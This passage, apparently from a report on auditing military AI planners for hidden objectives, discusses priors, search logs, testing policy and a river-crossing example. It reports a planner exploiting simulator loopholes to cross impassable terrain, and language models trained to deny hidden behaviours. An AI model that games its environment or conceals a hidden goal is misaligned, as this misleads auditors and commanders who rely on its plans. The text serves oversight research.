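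The training record helps explain the prior. If the southern route never did well in training, the prior correctly summarises a narrow set of battles. If searches often favoured the southern route in similar battles, the network failed to learn from those searches. That would be more worrying, because more varied training might not fix it.

The search can also exploit flaws in the simulator. In early experiments by Goecks and colleagues, a commander learned to drive its armoured units across terrain that should have been impassable. They warn that researchers often find such loopholes only by examining the trained policy carefully. A planner that used one would look as if it valued a strange route, but it would stop choosing that route once someone fixed the simulator.

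All of this assumes the auditor gets the access listed in the table. A contractor may offer only an interface that accepts a scenario and returns a plan. With only that, the auditor could move the defenders and discover the strange habit, but could not trace it to the prior or the evaluator.

### Planners compared with language models

Such a planner is easier to audit than a language model in several ways. Part of its objective is written as a formula. An auditor can replay the same battle with one unit moved, and the search log records the options the planner considered. The planner also can't verbally deny a hidden goal, unlike the models Sheshadri and colleagues questioned, which were trained to deny their hidden behaviours.

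A language model's own words often suggest what to investigate, but a planner gives no such hints. Surprising behaviour is also a less useful warning sign in a planner. DARPA wants SCEPTER to find "novel and surprising courses of action", so a strange plan may be what the user asked for. The OpSim commander learned to fight only with its tanks and fighting vehicles and to keep its weaker units away from the enemy. This could be sound tactics, or it could work only because of how the Red force behaves in that simulation. Training the commander against different Red commanders would help show which, but someone would have to suspect a problem before trying this.

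The number of plans adds to the difficulty. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that two systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour and ranked them by the situation and the commander's intent. A person spending one minute on each solution would need over 100 hours to read them all. Commanders will read the top-ranked solutions, so the ranking rule largely determines which objective they serve. An auditor should also ask for a sample of the low-ranked solutions.

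For hidden objectives, the lack of hints probably outweighs a planner's advantages, because a fast simulator helps little if the investigator does not know what to vary.

### What testing rules ask for

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires realistic testing and evidence that a system works as expected against adversaries who adapt to it. The directive covers weapon systems, so it probably does not apply to software that only recommends plans to a headquarters. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, apply to military AI more broadly. They call for systems that people can understand and trace, and for well-defined uses, with testing for those uses throughout a system's life.

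Newer programmes come with similar promises. According to *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026), the Pentagon says a system that turns intelligence into options for commanders will undergo "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". The stated aims are mission performance and compliance with legal and ethical obligations.

These requirements cover what a system does and how people use it, but do not specifically require anyone to look for an objective inside a trained network. The traceability requirement comes closest, since an auditor could cite it to request the code and the training record. TrojAI's tests did examine the networks themselves, but as research, not as a condition for using a system.

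Realistic testing could catch the river-crossing planner's habit, but only if someone defended the northern bridge. If every test used the original map, the planner would cross in the north, win its battles and pass.
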